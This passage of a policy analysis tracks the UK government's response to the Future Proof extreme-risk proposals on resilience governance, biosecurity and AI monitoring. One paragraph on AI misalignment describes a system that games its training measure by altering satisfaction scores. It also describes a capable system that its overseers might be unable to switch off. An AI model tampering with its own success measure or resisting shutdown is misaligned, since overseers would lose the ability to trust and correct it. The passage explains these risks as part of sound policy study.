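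The annual statement had a similar weakness, because ministers would be assessing their own work. They would have to tell Parliament once a year about the main risks and how well the government was dealing with them, which was more than they had done before. In the first statement, in December 2023, the minister told MPs that the changes, including the Resilience Directorate, had "greatly improved our resilience", according to the UK Government's text. There was no independent auditor to confirm or dispute this.

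The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) responded fairly warmly to the Framework, praising the new Head of Resilience, the Directorate, the sub-committee and the annual statement. It was especially interested in a promise of clear ownership for every risk, including complex and catastrophic ones, which it thought would be a major improvement if officials did it thoroughly and with outside experts. CLTR advises officials directly and so had good reasons to be polite to them, but the praise was deserved, if only because a group of ministers was overseeing these preparations again.

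In published evidence to another parliamentary committee, a witness said more bluntly that the Framework failed on the overall governance of risk. The witness said that for a new pathogen, someone outside the responsible department should oversee that department's work, and independent experts answerable to Parliament should scrutinise both. That committee had also called for a chief risk officer, and the witness noted that the government had not created the post.

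In the researchers' proposed structure, the Chief Risk Officer and the supporting office count as partly adopted because the government created a weaker version of each. The units in departments count as acknowledged because ministers promised clearer ownership of catastrophic risks but had not announced any new teams to provide it. The institute also counts as acknowledged because the government agreed that somebody should check preparations more rigorously but did not set up an independent body to do so. The government took no public action on the oversight committee with an independent chair. *Future Proof* combined all of these proposals with reform of the national risk assessment in a single recommendation, which counts as partly adopted overall.

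### The debate of January 2023

Peers debated the committee's report on 12 January 2023. One of the committee's members said it had recommended the new office because governments need independent challenge to avoid complacency and groupthink, and added that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had shown what happens when nobody can challenge a dictator (Parallel Parliament, 2023). The argument for independent challenge was sound, though the comparison was exaggerated. Before Covid-19, officials had been confident in their influenza plans, and no outsider had the standing to tell them they were wrong.

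Baroness Neville-Rolfe, the Cabinet Office minister, praised the report and said the government had accepted nearly all of its recommendations in whole or in part. In the same reply, the government declined to create a new body (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, 2023).

The first claim is fair if agreeing with a principle counts as partial acceptance. But the recommendations were not equally important. Six of the 30 depended on the Office for Preparedness and Resilience for tasks such as auditing departments, setting standards or working out how much money was needed. Without the office, the government could still accept that plans should meet a standard, but it would decide for itself what the standard was and whether plans met it. The refusal came 12 days after the cut-off date for grading, so if the cut-off had been a fortnight later, the institute might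 well have been graded as declined.

### A permanent red team

Ord and colleagues also wanted a permanent red team, costing about £800,000 a year. Ord's working paper proposed a team of six cyber-security experts. *Future Proof* gave the team a broader remit, with scenarios that included the release of a virus as well as a major cyber attack, the loss of the big cloud computing companies and a long period without the internet.

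The red team's experts would need security clearance. Ord and colleagues warned that the team might discover a weakness that would be dangerous to publish, or give a false sense of security if its members did not understand the institutions they were testing. They also said that the team would implement its own recommendations, but six experts could hardly do that across the whole of government. Their other suggestion, that the team report to Parliament or to one of the new risk bodies, was more realistic.

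The Lords committee also wanted exercises to include red-teaming where appropriate. In March 2022 the Cabinet Office accepted that every contingency plan should set out how and when officials would rehearse it. It also promised to issue guidance on methods such as wargames and to revive the National Exercising Programme. In the Framework, the government repeated the promise about exercises. By the end of 2022 it had not announced a permanent red team, so the request counts as acknowledged.

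### A study of the electricity grid

*Future Proof* asked the government to pay for a comprehensive study of how to protect the grid against storms, solar storms, cyber and physical attacks, and electromagnetic pulses, which are bursts of energy that can destroy electronics. The timing was good because Britain was rebuilding much of the network to carry renewable power, and building protection into a new system is usually cheaper than adding it later.

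The request for a study was less well developed than the others. Ord and colleagues gave no cost for it, although they did for most of their other proposals for new staff. They also listed some of the solutions before anyone had done the study, including a national network of small test grids that could run through a long blackout, and wireless networks that could repair themselves after a cyber attack. These might be good ideas, but a study should compare them with simpler measures, such as keeping more spare transformers. The government had announced no such study by the end of 2022.

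### International action

The researchers thought Britain could lead other countries once it had improved its own system. They suggested three main steps. Chief risk officers from around the world would meet every year to compare their national risk assessments, much as central bankers cooperate through the Bank for International Settlements. Countries would commit to spending a fixed share of national income on extreme risks. Britain would build support for a Treaty on the Risks to the Future of Humanity, starting with countries such as Australia, Japan and New Zealand.

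The network of chief risk officers was the most practical of these ideas, because it would be cheap and would not need every country to join. Countries that had experienced SARS had better plans for Covid-19, and regular meetings might have helped Britain learn from them sooner. But Britain would realistically need to appoint its own chief risk officer before hosting the network.

Ord and colleagues modelled the spending target partly on the 0.7% of national income that rich countries have promised to spend on aid. The example was unfortunate because Britain, which had put that figure into law, cut its aid budget to 0.5% in 2021, the year *Future Proof* came out.

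The treaty was the most ambitious step and the least likely to happen. The idea came from Guglielmo Verdirame, a barrister, who proposed it when arguing for how the world should respond to China's role in the pandemic. He wanted UN Security Council resolutions to back the treaty, but China can veto those.

In its March 2022 response, the Cabinet Office promised to cover international agreements in its resilience strategy and described its support for a World Health Organization network to track dangerous germs. This was valuable work on pandemics, but the researchers had asked for global action on "all extreme risks, not just pandemics". By the end of 2022 there had been no public action on the network, the spending target or the treaty.

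### What the Covid-19 inquiry recommended

The strongest support for the researchers' structure came in July 2024, when Hallett's first inquiry report recommended abolishing the lead department system for emergencies that affect the whole country. The Cabinet Office would lead instead, monitoring other departments' preparations and taking problems to a committee of senior ministers. A new independent body, set up by law, would advise the government and assess its planning. Hallett also wanted the civil service to use outside red teams regularly.

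Hallett's proposals are close to the three lines of defence, though they covered civil emergencies in general and did not include an institute for extreme risks. Departments would still do much of the practical work, the Cabinet Office would oversee them with real authority, and outsiders would check the result. Hallett's public inquiry had far more evidence than Ord had in 2021, including testimony from the officials who had run the old system.

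The government, by then under Labour, had announced its own review of national resilience that July. In its formal reply the following year, it said the review would consider the inquiry's recommendations. It had already replaced the existing ministerial groups with a single cabinet committee on resilience. By June 2025, officials considered the recommendation for a simpler structure complete and were reviving the groups that oversee each catastrophic risk, according to the UK Government's *Module 1 Implementation Update* (2025).

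Ministers were less willing to change who was responsible for the risks. In the Resilience Action Plan of July 2025, they kept the lead department system and gave the Cabinet Office what a critic in Parliament called, in Westminster Brief's *Government Resilience Action Plan*, a "central but supporting role". The critic complained that this spread responsibility too widely and left nobody in charge. At the start of 2026, Britain still had the lead department system, which Hallett had wanted to abolish, and lacked the independent body that was supposed to check its plans.

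## Preventing and detecting biological threats

Under the lead department system, the health department planned for pandemics. But a pandemic could also begin with a laboratory accident or a weapons programme, and nobody in government was clearly responsible for all these threats. Ord and colleagues wanted one organisation to be responsible for them all. They also asked for a prize for better diagnosis, a council and a liaison officer, checks on DNA orders, and more research.

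Several of these ideas were older than Covid-19. In August 2019, fifteen specialists met in Oxford for four hours to prepare evidence for a parliamentary inquiry. They narrowed 46 ideas to four, according to *UK Government's approach to emerging infectious diseases and bioweapons* (Nelson, Bonsall and colleagues, 2019). They recommended a national centre, a leadership council, a liaison officer, and a Home Office minister responsible for dual-use research, meaning useful scientific work that could also be used to cause harm. *Future Proof* later included all of these except the minister.

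### Why the researchers feared people more than nature

Ord and colleagues thought pandemics caused by accident or attack were a greater concern this century than natural ones. They relied partly on Ord's point that evolution, unlike a weapons programme, does not aim to kill. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) point out that no known disease combines the worst features of all the others, but they worry that advances in biotechnology could let people create one that does. Piers Millett later contributed to *Future Proof*.

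Even careful institutions have lost control of germs. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 accidents and deliberate releases. (Gregory Lewis was another *Future Proof* contributor.) Many infected one person or nobody, but they include an anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons site in 1979 that killed more than 100 people, and an influenza outbreak in 1977 that infected millions. The 1977 strain closely resembled viruses from the 1950s, which suggests that people had reintroduced it. The real number of accidents is probably much higher, because laboratories have good reasons not to report them. Other researchers who searched medical papers had found only three of the 71.

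Deliberate biological attacks have killed few people outside wars. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a review of 24 biological crimes and 42 terrorist incidents over roughly four decades, which together caused six deaths. States have been more dangerous. At least one state was running a biological weapons programme for most of the twentieth century, and the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people after the Soviet Union had signed the treaty banning such weapons, as Bostrom told the Integrated Review.

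None of this history includes a catastrophe on the scale the researchers feared, so they had to rely on judgement. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave their estimates in an informal survey. The review article *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* reports the median answers.

| Outcome before 2100 | Natural pandemic | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 billion deaths | 5% | 10% |
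| Human extinction | 0.05% | 2% |

Respondents rated an engineered pandemic 40 times as likely as a natural one to cause human extinction, but only twice as likely to kill a billion people. The difference would presumably shrink further, or reverse, for a pandemic like Covid-19. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes, so they may have been more worried than other experts.

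Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried to find firmer numbers by extrapolating from past attacks, wars and estimates of laboratory accidents. Their highest result, for terrorism, was a 1.4 in a million chance of extinction per year. Over a century, that is about 1 in 7,000, which is more than 200 times lower than Ord's figure of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and close to his 1 in 10,000 for natural ones. They called their models conservative because they had assumed that the future would resemble the past and had left out the possibility that biotechnology would give far more people access to far more destructive weapons.

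The ranking depends almost entirely on a forecast about technology. The forecast is reasonable, since the tools have become cheaper and easier to use, but making a weapon also takes skill and dangerous material. One witness to the parliamentary inquiry stressed that both are hard to acquire.

*The Integrated Review and biosecurity* (Beckett, 2020), a letter to the Prime Minister from the chair of Parliament's national security committee, reported that the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, unlike the researchers, considered natural hazards a greater risk than malicious biological threats. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the official risk assessment covered plausible emergencies over the next two years, while the researchers were considering the worst thing that could happen in a century.

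Ord and colleagues asked only for human-caused pandemics to get "similar attention" to natural ones. Human-caused pandemics could deserve that even if they were not the larger danger.

### One body for all biological threats

*Proposal for a New UK National Institute for Biological Security* (Nelson and Lewis, 2020), a three-page FHI working paper, contained the most detailed plan for a new organisation. The institute would operate alongside the government and have four priorities.

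One of the institute's aims was to prevent the use of biological weapons, which Nelson and Lewis wanted the government to take as seriously as nuclear weapons. They thought officials neglected the threat from states compared with the threat from terrorists. Another aim was to help get new defences ready for use. Existing measures were either quick, like social distancing, or highly effective, like vaccines, but not both. The institute would also promote responsible biotechnology around the world, partly by studying how often laboratories had accidents and why. Finally, it would train specialists and bring together people from government, universities and industry.

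*Future Proof* adopted all four priorities almost word for word, called the organisation a National Centre for Biosecurity, and priced it at £1 million a year. At the average cost per head in Ord's three lines of defence, that would pay for about a dozen people, enough for a small think tank, which is much of what Nelson and Lewis had in mind. But *Future Proof* also proposed making the body accountable for the country's preparations. Its staff could discover that a hospital plan was poor or that nobody was inspecting a certain kind of laboratory, but other departments would control the money and powers needed to fix these problems.

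As a fallback, Ord and colleagues suggested that the new UK Health Security Agency could take on many or all of the four priorities, which they called "another viable solution". Cassidy Nelson had been more sceptical four months earlier. In the Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), Nelson doubted that an agency focused on responding to outbreaks could also prepare for every kind of biological threat. Nelson thought ministers would have to build that work into the agency very carefully or give it to a separate body.

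Opi Outhwaite, a legal scholar at the same hearing, thought the government's new organisations looked like traditional public health bodies. Catherine Rhodes, a Cambridge biosecurity researcher, feared that institutions designed during a pandemic would concentrate too much on Covid-19. Despite these drawbacks, a health agency would already have laboratories, scientists and a budget, which a centre costing £1 million a year would lack. The agency was a sensible place for detecting diseases and preparing hospitals, but a worse fit for stopping weapons programmes or overseeing risky research, which depend more on diplomats, the intelligence services and the organisations that fund science.

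Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy had already asked for a centre in *Biosecurity and national security*, published in December 2020. The Oxford group had prepared its evidence for the inquiry that led to this report. The committee described a "striking absence of leadership" on biological security. Britain had published a Biological Security Strategy in 2018, but the board responsible for carrying it out had met only twice by October 2020, and the ministerial committee it was supposed to report to no longer existed.

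The committee's centre would advise on diseases that spread from animals, drug-resistant infections, laboratory safety and reluctance to take vaccines, and contribute to the national risk assessment. A separate task force in the Cabinet Office would lead the government's work and check whether departments had done theirs. This was arguably better than the researchers' design in *Future Proof*, because it left leadership to people close to ministers and did not expect a small group of experts to command departments, but it put less emphasis on weapons.

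The government's answer appears in the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Biosecurity and national security*, published on 2 March 2021. Ministers neither accepted nor explicitly rejected the proposal for a centre. They pointed to the new health agency, then called the National Institute for Health Protection, and said they were urgently working out where responsibility for biosecurity should sit. They also thought it unwise to commit to a new approach before learning all the lessons of Covid-19. This was a fair reason to delay a full strategy, but a weaker reason not to put somebody in charge in the meantime.

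### A prize for clinical metagenomics

An ordinary diagnostic test looks for a particular germ, so a doctor must first suspect it. Clinical metagenomics, which Bostrom wanted in hospitals nationwide, can find a germ nobody suspected because it reads all the genetic material in a patient's sample, including the patient's own and that of harmless microbes. Software then compares the results with a database of known germs and lists the closest matches. A germ new to science will have no exact match, but the software may still show which family it belongs to.

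Ord and colleagues estimated that sequencing cost about £100 a sample and expected it to become cheap enough for doctors to use whenever standard tests failed. Interpreting the data is the difficult part, because a sick person's sample can contain many microbes unrelated to the illness. Ord and colleagues therefore proposed a £3 million prize for the first group to build a system that could turn the raw data into results a doctor might use.

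With a prize, unlike a grant, the government does not have to guess which team will succeed, and it pays only if one does. Ord and colleagues wrote that prizes tend to be about ten times as cost-effective as ordinary research projects, partly because competitors overestimate their chances and spend their own money, but they gave no source for the figure. A prize needs clear criteria for winning, and "potentially clinically relevant results" is too vague. The organisers would have had to decide how many infections a system must identify, how quickly, and with how many false alarms.

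The prize would not have paid for any testing either. If British hospitals sent in 1,000 samples a day at £100 each, testing would cost £36.5 million a year, twelve times the prize. Some of that would be worth spending because the method would also help patients with ordinary infections that doctors could not identify. But unless the health service was ready to buy the winning system, the prize might have produced excellent software that few hospitals used.

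The researchers hoped to spot a new disease in "the first few infected patients". Whether this is possible depends on how many patients are tested. Suppose one in 50 infected people becomes ill enough to go to hospital, and hospitals sequence a sample from one in ten of those. On average, the first patient detected will be about the 500th person to catch the disease, and more people will catch it while that patient falls ill and the laboratory analyses the sample. If hospitals sequenced a sample from every patient who came in with the disease, the figure would fall to about 50. That is much better than discovering an outbreak months later, but it is more than a few patients, and it requires large-scale testing.

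Ord and colleagues also claimed that Covid-19 might well have taken a very different course if the technology had been widely available at the start of 2020. It would have shown at once, they wrote, that the virus resembled SARS but was new. That is true, but the discovery mattered most in China in late 2019. Chinese scientists had published the virus's genome by mid-January 2020, so British doctors already knew what they were looking for when Britain confirmed its first cases on 31 January.

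Britain then had 52 days before its first lockdown. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy blamed the government for failing to plan ahead for large-scale testing, contact tracing and border checks. Metagenomics would not have solved these problems. A better test would also have made little difference to the attitude Nelson recalled, that people in Britain could see what was happening in Italy and somehow thought it might not happen to them.

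Metagenomics might have helped more modestly, by finding the virus in patients nobody suspected of having it. Ministers would then have known sooner that it was spreading within Britain. For the next pandemic, the case for metagenomics is strongest if many countries use it, including the country where the disease first appears. A British prize could help by making the software better and cheaper for everyone.

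### A leadership council and a liaison officer

In 2021, British scientists had no obvious official to contact about worrying research. Journal editors had told the Oxford researchers that they did not know how to judge whether a paper was too dangerous to publish. The 2018 strategy had promised a central government contact for dual-use research, but Nelson and colleagues found a year later that the post was still vacant.

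The liaison officer was meant to fix this. The 2019 proposal placed the officer in the Home Office, with the job of getting to know the police, intelligence agencies, universities, companies and amateur laboratories. The model was an FBI agent who did similar work in the United States. Lord Willetts, a former science minister, told the Lords hearing about FBI staff who attended scientific conferences so that researchers would trust them enough to report a colleague who was going off the rails. One well-chosen person could do a lot of good in this role. (Scientists might also be wary of a colleague from the security services, so the officer would have to earn their trust.)

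The Biosecurity Leadership Council would bring the same groups together to shape policy. In the 2019 version, it would have one chair from inside government and one from outside, and would survey the risks and opportunities in biotechnology. *Future Proof* put the combined cost of the council and the officer at £1 million a year.

Britain already had a Synthetic Biology Leadership Council, which both the 2019 group and *Future Proof* suggested as a model. Willetts asked why it could not take on the extra work. Rhodes replied that the dangers went beyond synthetic biology and that a council would need to follow other technologies as well. That is a good argument for widening the membership, but perhaps not for creating a second council. A body whose main purpose was to develop an industry might also have been reluctant to recommend rules that slowed it.

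The bigger weakness was that neither the council nor the officer would have had the power to stop anything. The 2019 group had wanted a minister, who could have overseen a regulator and answered to Parliament for dual-use research. *Future Proof* kept the parts of the plan that helped people talk to each other but left out the minister, who would have been responsible. This is odd, because the report argued strongly for clear accountability elsewhere.

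### Checking orders for DNA

Researchers routinely order custom-made DNA from specialist companies for work such as developing medicines. These companies are well placed to notice if someone tries to buy DNA from a dangerous germ. A company that screens its orders compares the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks that the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate reason for the request. Staff can then question or refuse a suspicious order.

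Many large companies did this through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common set of rules. But membership was voluntary, and Britain had no rules or official guidance of its own when Nelson and colleagues wrote in 2019. No British law would then have required a company to check an order like the one *The Guardian* placed in 2006, for a short piece of smallpox DNA sent by post to a home in London. Nelson told the Lords in February 2021 that screening was still voluntary.

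Voluntary screening of DNA orders puts careful companies at a disadvantage. They pay for software and staff and sometimes delay honest customers, while a company that skips the checks can be cheaper and faster. Even if nearly every company takes part, someone with bad intentions needs only one that does not, and that company may be abroad, where British rules do not apply. Benchtop machines create another gap, because a laboratory that makes its own DNA does not have to order it.

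*Future Proof* asked for all DNA orders, including imports, to be screened to a stricter standard than the consortium's. If companies could not achieve full coverage on their own, the government would regulate at home and push for international rules. British exporters already needed a licence, on security grounds, to sell benchtop DNA synthesisers abroad, so officials had accepted that the machines could be dangerous. Ord and colleagues wanted the machines regulated but did not say who should be allowed to own one. Bostrom had made a clearer but more drastic proposal, that a few licensed companies make DNA for everyone else.

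Lord Rees worried at the hearing that enforcing biotechnology rules worldwide would be as hopeless as enforcing drug laws. Nelson answered that controls need not stop everybody, because making enough of the steps difficult greatly reduces the number of people who can succeed. This argument is persuasive for DNA screening, because the industry has far fewer sellers than the drug trade and most of them want to obey the law. It is less persuasive for a government with its own laboratories, and Nelson and Lewis expected states to pose a growing share of the danger.

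This request probably had the best ratio of benefit to cost of the five. *Future Proof* gave no cost estimate, but companies would have borne most of the expense, and many of them were already screening. A British law would have covered everything sold in Britain and given ministers an example to show other countries.

### More research, and more caution

The request for applied research was the vaguest of the five. Ord and colleagues wanted "significant investment" in technologies that could allow a fast and effective response to a new disease, but named no sum. Their main example was metagenomics. They also cited an American commission's proposal for an "Apollo Program" for biological defence, funded over many years.

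They also called for more caution about gain-of-function research, which makes germs more dangerous to study them. A modified germ could escape, and somebody could misuse the published results.

The size of this danger is very uncertain. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a major American assessment that put the annual chance of such research in the United States accidentally starting a global pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1%. The assessment also estimated that an escaped influenza virus, even an unmodified one, could kill between 4 million and 80 million people. Multiplying these ranges gives an average of between 80 and 80,000 deaths a year. A useful experiment might easily be worth the risk at the low end of that range, but very few would be at the high end.

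Ord thought such research added little to the risk of extinction, so the better reason for caution is the chance of another pandemic on the scale of Covid-19, whose origin is still disputed.

*Future Proof* did not suggest who should apply this caution or how. At the Lords hearing, Nelson had called for UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder, to assess the risks before it paid for a project, with a minister responsible for the system. *Future Proof* also left out two of Bostrom's proposals, the register of laboratory accidents and the "no-undercut" rule for funders. The register was a particular loss, because it would have been cheap and would have addressed the secrecy that Manheim and Lewis describe. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a later review, cites a study of 309 laboratory incidents between 2000 and 2021, about 69% of which involved mistakes in procedure.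 Other laboratories can learn from such mistakes only if they hear about them.

### What the government had done by the end of 2022

In early 2022, the government asked for evidence on a new Biological Security Strategy. Its consultation document, *Biological Security Strategy* (2022), covered accidental releases, deliberate attacks and dual-use research as well as natural outbreaks. This was an advance on the Integrated Review, which had barely mentioned the human causes. CSER researchers were among those who replied. In *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry*, Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues (2022) again asked for a body to coordinate the work.

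The strategy was still unpublished at the end of the year, so most of the decisions the researchers wanted were still to come.

| Request | Position on 31 December 2022 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| One body for all biological threats | a new health agency, but no body with the whole job | partly adopted |
| A prize for clinical metagenomics | a promise of better surveillance, but apparently no prize | acknowledged |
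| A leadership council and a liaison officer | a promise of closer links with universities and industry | acknowledged |
| Screening of DNA orders and regulation of machines | a review of dual-use research, with screening still voluntary | acknowledged |
| More applied research, and caution over gain-of-function work | new vaccine research, and the same review | partly adopted |

The grade for the single body is a little generous. The health agency's main job was protecting public health, and ministers had announced it before *Future Proof* came out. But Ord and colleagues had said they would accept an expanded version of the agency, and by 2022 it was doing part of what they wanted. On research, the government signed a ten-year partnership with the vaccine company Moderna in December 2022 that included research and manufacturing in Britain. It is hard to say whether this was enough, since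 *Future Proof* had not set a target.

### The 2023 strategy and after

The UK government finally published its *Biological Security Strategy* on 12 June 2023, announcing a Biothreats Radar to monitor dangers in real time. UK Investor Magazine's *A beneficiary of the new UK Biological Security Strategy* reported that the strategy also planned a dedicated minister and a leadership council. The researchers had called for both since 2019, though the 2019 group had wanted a minister specifically for dual-use research.

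In *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)*, Rose, Nelson and colleagues welcomed the formal arrangements for leadership and accountability and linked a new system for getting expert advice to the 2019 submission. Nelson had by then moved from FHI to CLTR.

The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* called the strategy world-leading but found that the first year's work had fallen behind schedule and that some departments were concentrating on chronic risks. The Labour government elected in July 2024 kept the strategy. McFadden (2024), the minister in charge, told Parliament in October that the government still aimed to make Britain resilient to a range of biological threats by 2030.

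That month the government also published guidance on DNA screening, which recommended that companies check both orders and customers. This gave Britain an official standard, which it had lacked in 2019, but companies did not have to follow it.

By 2025 ministers had adopted the case for metagenomics. In the foreword to the government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report*, McFadden wrote that the technology could identify unexpected pathogens in the first few patients "rather than months later", a phrase that also appears in *Future Proof*. The government had also launched a consortium on microbial forensics, which can help trace where a germ came from, and signed up to the World Health Organization's agreement on pandemics.

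The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report*, published the following year and covering the period to July 2026, records the opening of Moderna's vaccine factory at Harwell and a pledge of significant investment in a Network of National Biosecurity Centres. The network's name is very similar to that of the National Centre for Biosecurity in *Future Proof*, but Ord and colleagues had wanted one organisation to be responsible for the full range of threats, and the strategy divides its goals among several. For example, the Cabinet Office is responsible for the Biothreats Radar, and the UK Health Security Agency is responsible for telling the public about biological risks.

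## Monitoring AI, hiring experts and funding AI safety research

Ord and colleagues wanted the government to monitor AI as carefully as it monitored germs. Leaving military systems aside, they asked for four things: a team to track progress in AI, more technical experts in government, free computing for researchers, and more research on making AI safe. The first three would have cost £37.1 million a year, nearly all of it for computing, and they gave no cost for the fourth.

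### The dangers, and the date of 2040

They sorted the risks into three groups, following a 2019 essay by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. Misuse means using AI to do harm, for example by faking a video to cause political trouble. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Structural risks come from the way AI changes incentives and the balance of power, even without misuse or accidents. For example, AI could put many people out of work quickly, or leave a few companies and states with far more power than everyone else.

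Car crashes and fake videos are not extreme risks, but Ord and colleagues argued that the stakes would rise as AI spread into areas such as energy systems, and that even the AI of 2021 could contribute to an extreme risk if people used it widely enough. They did not describe how, so a sceptical official could easily have read this part as a list of ordinary problems with a much bigger worry added at the end.

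The bigger worry was AI at or above human intelligence whose goals did not match human ones. Designers have to give a learning system a measure of success, which rarely captures exactly what they want. A company might train a system to raise customers' satisfaction scores and find that it has learned to alter the scores. In a weak system this is a nuisance, because people can notice the fault and switch the system off. If the system could plan better than the people in charge of it, they might not be able to.

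*Future Proof* does not name the survey behind its median date of 2040 for human-level AI. Its description best fits one that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, in which 170 of the 549 people invited replied. The median respondent saw an even chance that by 2040 machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. If this was the source, the figure was about eight years old when *Future Proof* came out. A larger survey had since given a later date, though for a higher standard. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by about 2061.

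Both surveys together would have given ministers a fairer picture, but the earlier date now looks more plausible because by late 2026 many people in the field expected human-level AI well before 2040.

### A team to track progress

Ord and colleagues thought Britain would keep reacting late to AI unless the government could follow the field itself. They wanted £600,000 a year for officials to develop ways of measuring progress in AI and its effects on society, and for grants to outside researchers doing the same. The team could sit in the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body that advised on the use of data and AI and already did some monitoring, or in the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. At the average cost per head in Ord's three lines of defence, the money would have paid for about seven people, or fewer if some of it went on grants.

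*Future Proof* spent less than two pages on this. Jess Whittlestone, who had contributed to its AI section, made the full argument two months later in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, written with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Whittlestone and Clark (2021) pointed out that governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but had nothing similar for AI. When a new use of AI alarmed them, governments consulted experts, which was slow. Yet much of the information they needed was already public. AI researchers post most of their papers online and test their systems on shared sets of problems, called benchmarks, so anyone can see which abilities are improving. Facial recognition and fake video had been in development for well over a decade before they became political problems.

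The proposal covered both AI systems already in use and emerging abilities. Facial recognition was the best example of a system in use. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems from companies including IBM and Microsoft worked less consistently for some genders and skin types than for others, and IBM updated its product in response. The following year America's standards agency tested more than a hundred systems and published 1,200 pages of analysis. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to repeat such tests continuously, because companies keep updating their products and a test can soon be out of date.

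To track emerging abilities, officials could count papers in each field and follow benchmark scores. They could also compare benchmarks. Researchers test image recognition on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and on harder versions built from confusing photographs, cartoons and sculptures. If scores rose much faster on the ordinary pictures than on the hard ones, the systems would be getting more capable faster than they were getting reliable. Where no good test existed, a government could create one. Amazon did this for warehouse robots between 2015 and 2017 with an annual contest in picking up and storing objects, then ended it, apparently because progress was slower than it had hoped. That result would have been useful to a labour ministry worried about warehouse jobs.

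The idea most relevant to extreme risks was to monitor computing power. Language models had been improving fairly predictably as developers used more computing power to train them, so a government that knew who was using the most could guess who would build the most capable systems next, before anyone released them.

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do the core of this work themselves, because the results would then be more likely to answer policymakers' questions and the work would train a group of officials who understood the technology. They saw that the plan could easily fail if the measuring team had no connection to decision-makers. They suggested starting with small pilot projects, such as a national record of harm caused by AI, and doing each one for a department with a clear need for it.

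Most of Whittlestone and Clark's examples were about bias, medicine, robots and economic competitiveness. This probably made the plan more appealing to ministers, since even one with no interest in human extinction might want to know how British AI companies compared with French ones. But a team of seven could easily have spent all its time on such questions. The plan also relied mainly on what an ordinary customer could find out. Whittlestone and Clark said they were not asking for privileged access to companies' secrets, though they thought industry and government might share some confidential information about security threats. Companies could accept that, but without such access the team would learn little about a dangerous system that its developer had not yet released.

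*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, asks for more than the campaign did. It calls for laws that require companies to report incidents, their stocks of hardware and what their systems can do, and that protect employees who speak out. Without such laws, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. The paper also accepts that existing benchmarks often miss important abilities, which is a problem for both its plan and the campaign's.

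Whittlestone and Clark ended by predicting what would happen if governments did nothing. Officials would fall further behind companies in their knowledge of AI, some new product would take them by surprise, and they would then make laws in a hurry. Industry would also set up its own measuring schemes for its own purposes.

### Experts in Parliament and the civil service

A monitoring team needs skilled people, and Ord and colleagues thought technical knowledge of AI was "sorely lacking" in government. The government already had schemes to bring in people with digital skills, including a fellowship at 10 Downing Street and a training programme for data scientists. The researchers wanted to add something like TechCongress, an American programme that places technologists in the offices of members of Congress, usually for a year. The British version would place experts in AI governance and ethics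 in Parliament and the civil service.

They also proposed that departments such as the Home Office, and the data protection regulator, create permanent jobs for specialists in AI and cyber security, who would check the AI used in areas like policing, finance and vital infrastructure. A central fund would help public bodies pay these specialists' salaries. Existing civil servants would be able to apply for money to study AI, as they already could for economics through the Treasury.

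The permanent jobs would probably have mattered most. A fellow on a one-year placement brings fresh knowledge but leaves just after learning how a department works, and may go back to a company the department regulates. Permanent staff avoid both problems but are hard to recruit, because AI companies pay far more than the civil service. The salary fund was meant to help, but at the same average cost as before, £1.5 million would have paid for only about 17 people across all four measures, and good AI specialists would have cost more than average.

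Placing experts in Parliament was the most distinctive part of the request. Ministers have departments to advise them, but MPs questioning them about AI have only a small personal staff and a shared research service. Even two or three fellows working for select committees could have made it harder for ministers to give vague answers.

### Free computing for researchers

Training a large AI system means running thousands of specialised chips for weeks, and by 2021 few universities could afford this. Lambda, a cloud-computing company, estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would cost about $4.6 million at ordinary commercial prices. The £35 million a year that the researchers wanted would have paid for about ten such runs, excluding the cost of the many smaller experiments that come first.

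Ord and colleagues thought this shortage affected which questions researchers could study. Companies had the machines and used them for work that would soon be profitable, while academics who wanted to study the dangers of large models often could not run one. Ord and colleagues proposed a fund to provide free or subsidised computing for work on AI safety, security or alignment, or on socially beneficial uses of AI. The United States was looking into something similar.

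A very wide range of work would qualify, including medical diagnosis, clean energy, the United Nations' development goals, privacy and fairness. Others could use the machines to audit commercial and government AI, to search AI systems for faults with the help of other AI, or to build freely available alternatives to commercial models. *Future Proof* did not say how much of the computing each group would get. If the fund had ranked projects by their likely benefit over the next few years, most of the computing might have gone to medicine, which would have helped patients but done little about extreme risks.

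The freely available models are harder to defend. They would have let academics study a large model's inner workings without a company's permission, but criminals could have downloaded them too, and nobody can recall a model once others have copies. This is hard to reconcile with the concern about misuse a few pages earlier. GovAI, a research centre that began as part of FHI, later recommended structured access in its evidence to the government on computing. Under structured access, outsiders can use and test a model through a controlled service without receiving a copy.

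### Research on making AI safe

*Future Proof* asked for more public money for technical safety research in four areas, which deal with different ways a system could go wrong.

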